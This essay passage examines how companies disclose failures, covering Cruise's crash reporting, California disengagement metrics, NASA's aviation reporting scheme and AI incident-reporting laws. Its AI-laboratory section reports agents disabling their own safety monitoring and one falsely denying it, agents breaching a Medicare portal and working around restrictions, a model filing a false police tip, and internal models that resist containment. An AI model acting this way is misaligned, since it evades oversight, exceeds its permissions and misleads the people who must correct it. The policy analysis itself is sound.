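The law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to government. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who specialises in automated driving, noted that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. San Francisco's transport agency wanted an independent investigation, but the state commission relied on the law firm's instead.

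Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion, although companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial.

There is good evidence that Cruise was disorganised. Its chief lawyer and its head of global government affairs both said they went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. A paralegal had the main responsibility for the federal crash reports. A company planning to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the video within hours and discussed it openly with city officials. Once several agencies had the video, discovery was almost certain, so on the economists' calculation Cruise should have told everyone immediately.

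There is also good evidence that Cruise's leaders feared the news coverage. The first stories blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan. One executive wrote that night that the company was "under siege" and would "lose every time". Cruise counted 165 news items, more than for any of its earlier incidents, when it wanted permission to expand. Its leaders refused to correct the public account partly because a correction would start another round of coverage.

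Fear best explains what Cruise deliberately chose to tell journalists. It also affected the briefings, because staff arrived determined to prove that the Nissan had caused the crash. Poor leadership better explains why nobody went back to the DMV to check what the agency had understood. Some of the reporting problems predated the crash. When Cruise reviewed its earlier federal reports, it had to add details about the driving system's role to four of them, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

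It is more doubtful that the demand for near-perfection was to blame. A car that drives on with a person under it fails even the standard of matching human drivers, so a more forgiving standard would not have removed Cruise's reason to keep quiet. Boeing's silence about the 737 MAX's software protected a sales promise rather than a reputation for perfection. A more forgiving public might have changed how Cruise's staff acted on the first night, when they were defending the company against blame for a collision that a human driver had caused.

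### Measures that companies help to define

A company can also improve its record by influencing what counts as a failure, without hiding any particular one. For years California required companies testing automated vehicles to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take over. Journalists used the figures to rank companies, but each company judged for itself which takeovers safety had required. In its report for 2018, Apple listed almost 70,000 disengagements in about 80,000 miles. But partway through that year it began counting only those it considered important, and it recorded 28 in the last 56,000 miles.

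Apple explained the change openly, and there were good reasons not to count every precaution. But a company could also improve its figures by testing on easy roads or, worse, by encouraging its drivers to take over later. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's president and chief technology officer, argued in 2020 that the figures were of little use for judging whether a car was ready for the public. The figures also covered only driving under test permits, so a company didn't have to report disengagements from its commercial service.

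The California DMV dropped disengagement reports in April 2026, as part of the changes announced in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists several other things that companies must now report.

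| New report | What counts | How a company could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilisation | a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | little room, since other drivers can see the car |
| Hard braking in tests | slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | tune the car to brake just below the threshold |
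| System failure in tests | the test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | decide that no malfunction occurred |

Immobilisation reports have to include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. They therefore show excessive caution, which crash counts don't. The system-failure report is weaker because companies may not have to count a takeover when a system that is working properly misjudges a cyclist. Stakeholders proposed it to the DMV as a replacement for disengagement reports, arguing that it would avoid burdensome reports of routine events.

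The same rules may make it less risky for companies to report failures. Previously the DMV could only suspend a permit, revoke it or persuade a company to accept limits voluntarily, as it did with Cruise's fleet. It can now restrict the number of cars, the area, the hours or the types of road. A company that reports a moderate fault can expect a moderate restriction, such as Waymo's freeway ban, and doesn't have to risk its whole business.

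NHTSA publishes federal crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written description of the crash. In 2025 Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin withheld, while Waymo let the public read its own. NHTSA still sees the full text, but redaction prevents outsiders from judging who caused the crash. Cruise also blacked out much of the description of its collision-detection system before publishing Exponent's analysis. Some of these redactions may protect real trade secrets, but readers can't tell how much.

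### Incidents at AI laboratories

In 2026 AI companies began publishing lists of their own systems' misbehaviour. By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases involving its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). On 20 October it described two more recent cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

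Such cases were published rather than hidden, but some of the people affected heard about them late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

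Anthropic published a similar account on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and a report in The Business Times, the police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

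The economists' calculation doesn't predict that Anthropic would disclose the false tip. The police had already discarded it, so there was almost no chance that anyone outside Anthropic would trace it to Claude. But companies have other reasons to disclose. Employees can leak what managers leave out, and a company that reports small failures may be more credible when it denies large ones. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, as Nusca reported in November, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important risks.

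Slow detection and slow notification can both cause delay, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring helps a company that doesn't know what its agent has done, while a harsher penalty for silence matters only if the company has known for weeks and said nothing. The Philadelphia police complained about both kinds of delay. In the Medicare case, the most useful fact for judging OpenAI's conduct would be the date its staff first understood what the agent had done.

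Outsiders can't tell how complete a voluntary list of failures is. A company with 19 published cases may have behaved worse than a company with none, or it may have looked harder and been more honest. If customers and politicians treat the longer list as proof of worse safety, they reward companies for not looking for failures or not disclosing them.

#### Models that stay inside the company

A model withheld from release still poses some risks. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also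 debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

A high standard for release reduces some risks. Criminals can't ask an unreleased model for help, and its errors can't mislead millions of people. But staff may still use the model to write code and run experiments, someone may steal it, and it may escape its test environment. The incidents Anthropic reported happened during evaluations and internal use, but they still affected outside websites.

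Fewer people also see how an internal model behaves. Suppose one in 100 million users would notice and report a particular rare flaw on any given day. If a public model had 100 million users, the company would receive about one report a day. If only 3,000 employees used the model, and each was 100 times as likely to notice and report the flaw, the company would wait about 11 months for a report. The company would learn of the flaw much sooner if it released the model publicly, but the flaw could harm people in the meantime.

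So a high standard that applies only at release can shift risk to internal use, where outsiders can't see it. Lowering the standard would be a poor remedy, because companies would still use their models internally before release, and unsafe models would then reach the public as well. Regulators could instead apply the standard earlier. OpenAI voluntarily does a version of this by reviewing a research model before staff begin using it. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

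### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation combines a very strict safety standard with lenient treatment of people who admit mistakes. On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had passed the warning on to TWA's pilots.

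The FAA responded with a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may phone for details. They then remove everything that identifies the sender and send back the date-stamped part of the form that has the sender's name on it. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports on to the authorities.

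If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, the pilot can show the stamped slip and avoid a fine or suspension. The protection applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has had no violation in the previous five years. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place. In terms of the earlier calculation, the scheme cuts the penalty for an honest report almost to zero and leaves the penalty for silence unchanged. NASA also protects reporters from publicity, which Kaplow and Shavell's discounted fine can't do.

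NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn about hazards such as confusing charts and similar-sounding call signs. The clearest evidence that protection encourages reporting comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reports by aviation staff confidential and largely free of punishment. Its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year under the new law. Mistakes can't have increased 60-fold in a year, so fear must have been suppressing most reports.

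It is harder to establish whether the reports prevent crashes. Fatal accidents are too rare to show the effect of a single reporting scheme, and airlines improved their training and equipment over the same decades. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common an error is, because a rise may reflect more mistakes or more willingness to admit them.

The system also protects only individuals. For airlines and manufacturers, the FAA has a separate programme that waives fines for violations they promptly disclose and correct. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed compulsory crack inspections on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA later sought a $10.2 million fine and settled for $7.5 million. Such leniency depends on the regulator checking that the company has fixed the problem.

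Cruise also received some leniency from prosecutors for cooperating and for publishing its internal investigation, even though it told them about that investigation only after learning that they had opened their own. If companies can still get leniency at that point, they have little reason to come forward sooner.

Under an AI version of NASA's scheme, engineers could report near misses, such as an agent almost escaping its test environment, to a body with no power to punish them or their employer. That body would need the technical skill to understand the reports and the security to protect them, since a description of how an agent nearly escaped might help someone repeat it.

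### What AI law now requires

Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, but they differ on what counts as serious and how soon companies must report.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
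| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

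The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The code of practice is voluntary, although the AI Act itself requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's law has been in force since January 2026.

These laws would not necessarily have brought the incidents of 2026 to light sooner. Most parts of California's definition require death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A false police tip almost certainly falls outside the definition, and a breach of a foreign health portal with minor effects probably does too. The OpenAI agent that weakened its monitoring and then denied doing so comes closer to meeting it. Aviation's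 scheme, by contrast, collects mostly minor events.

None of these laws offers the protection that pilots get. In California, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report, but reporting brings no immunity. The state does exempt incident reports from its public records law, which reduces the publicity that reporting brings. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company notified them of the violation itself, which resembles Kaplow and Shavell's discount. But the Act's maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is 1% of a company's worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaking the main duties on high-risk systems. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests the opposite, that a hidden fault should bring a larger fine than an admitted one.

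California's law also makes hidden failures more likely to be discovered. It protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report them internally. These developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, which gives officials some information about models the public never sees.

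All the deadlines in the table start when a company learns of an incident or determines that one has happened. A company that monitors its agents closely will therefore have more to report, and sooner, than one that hardly monitors them. Regulators could correct for this by setting a minimum level of monitoring and checking it themselves. For example, they could plant harmless test incidents and time how long a company takes to find them.
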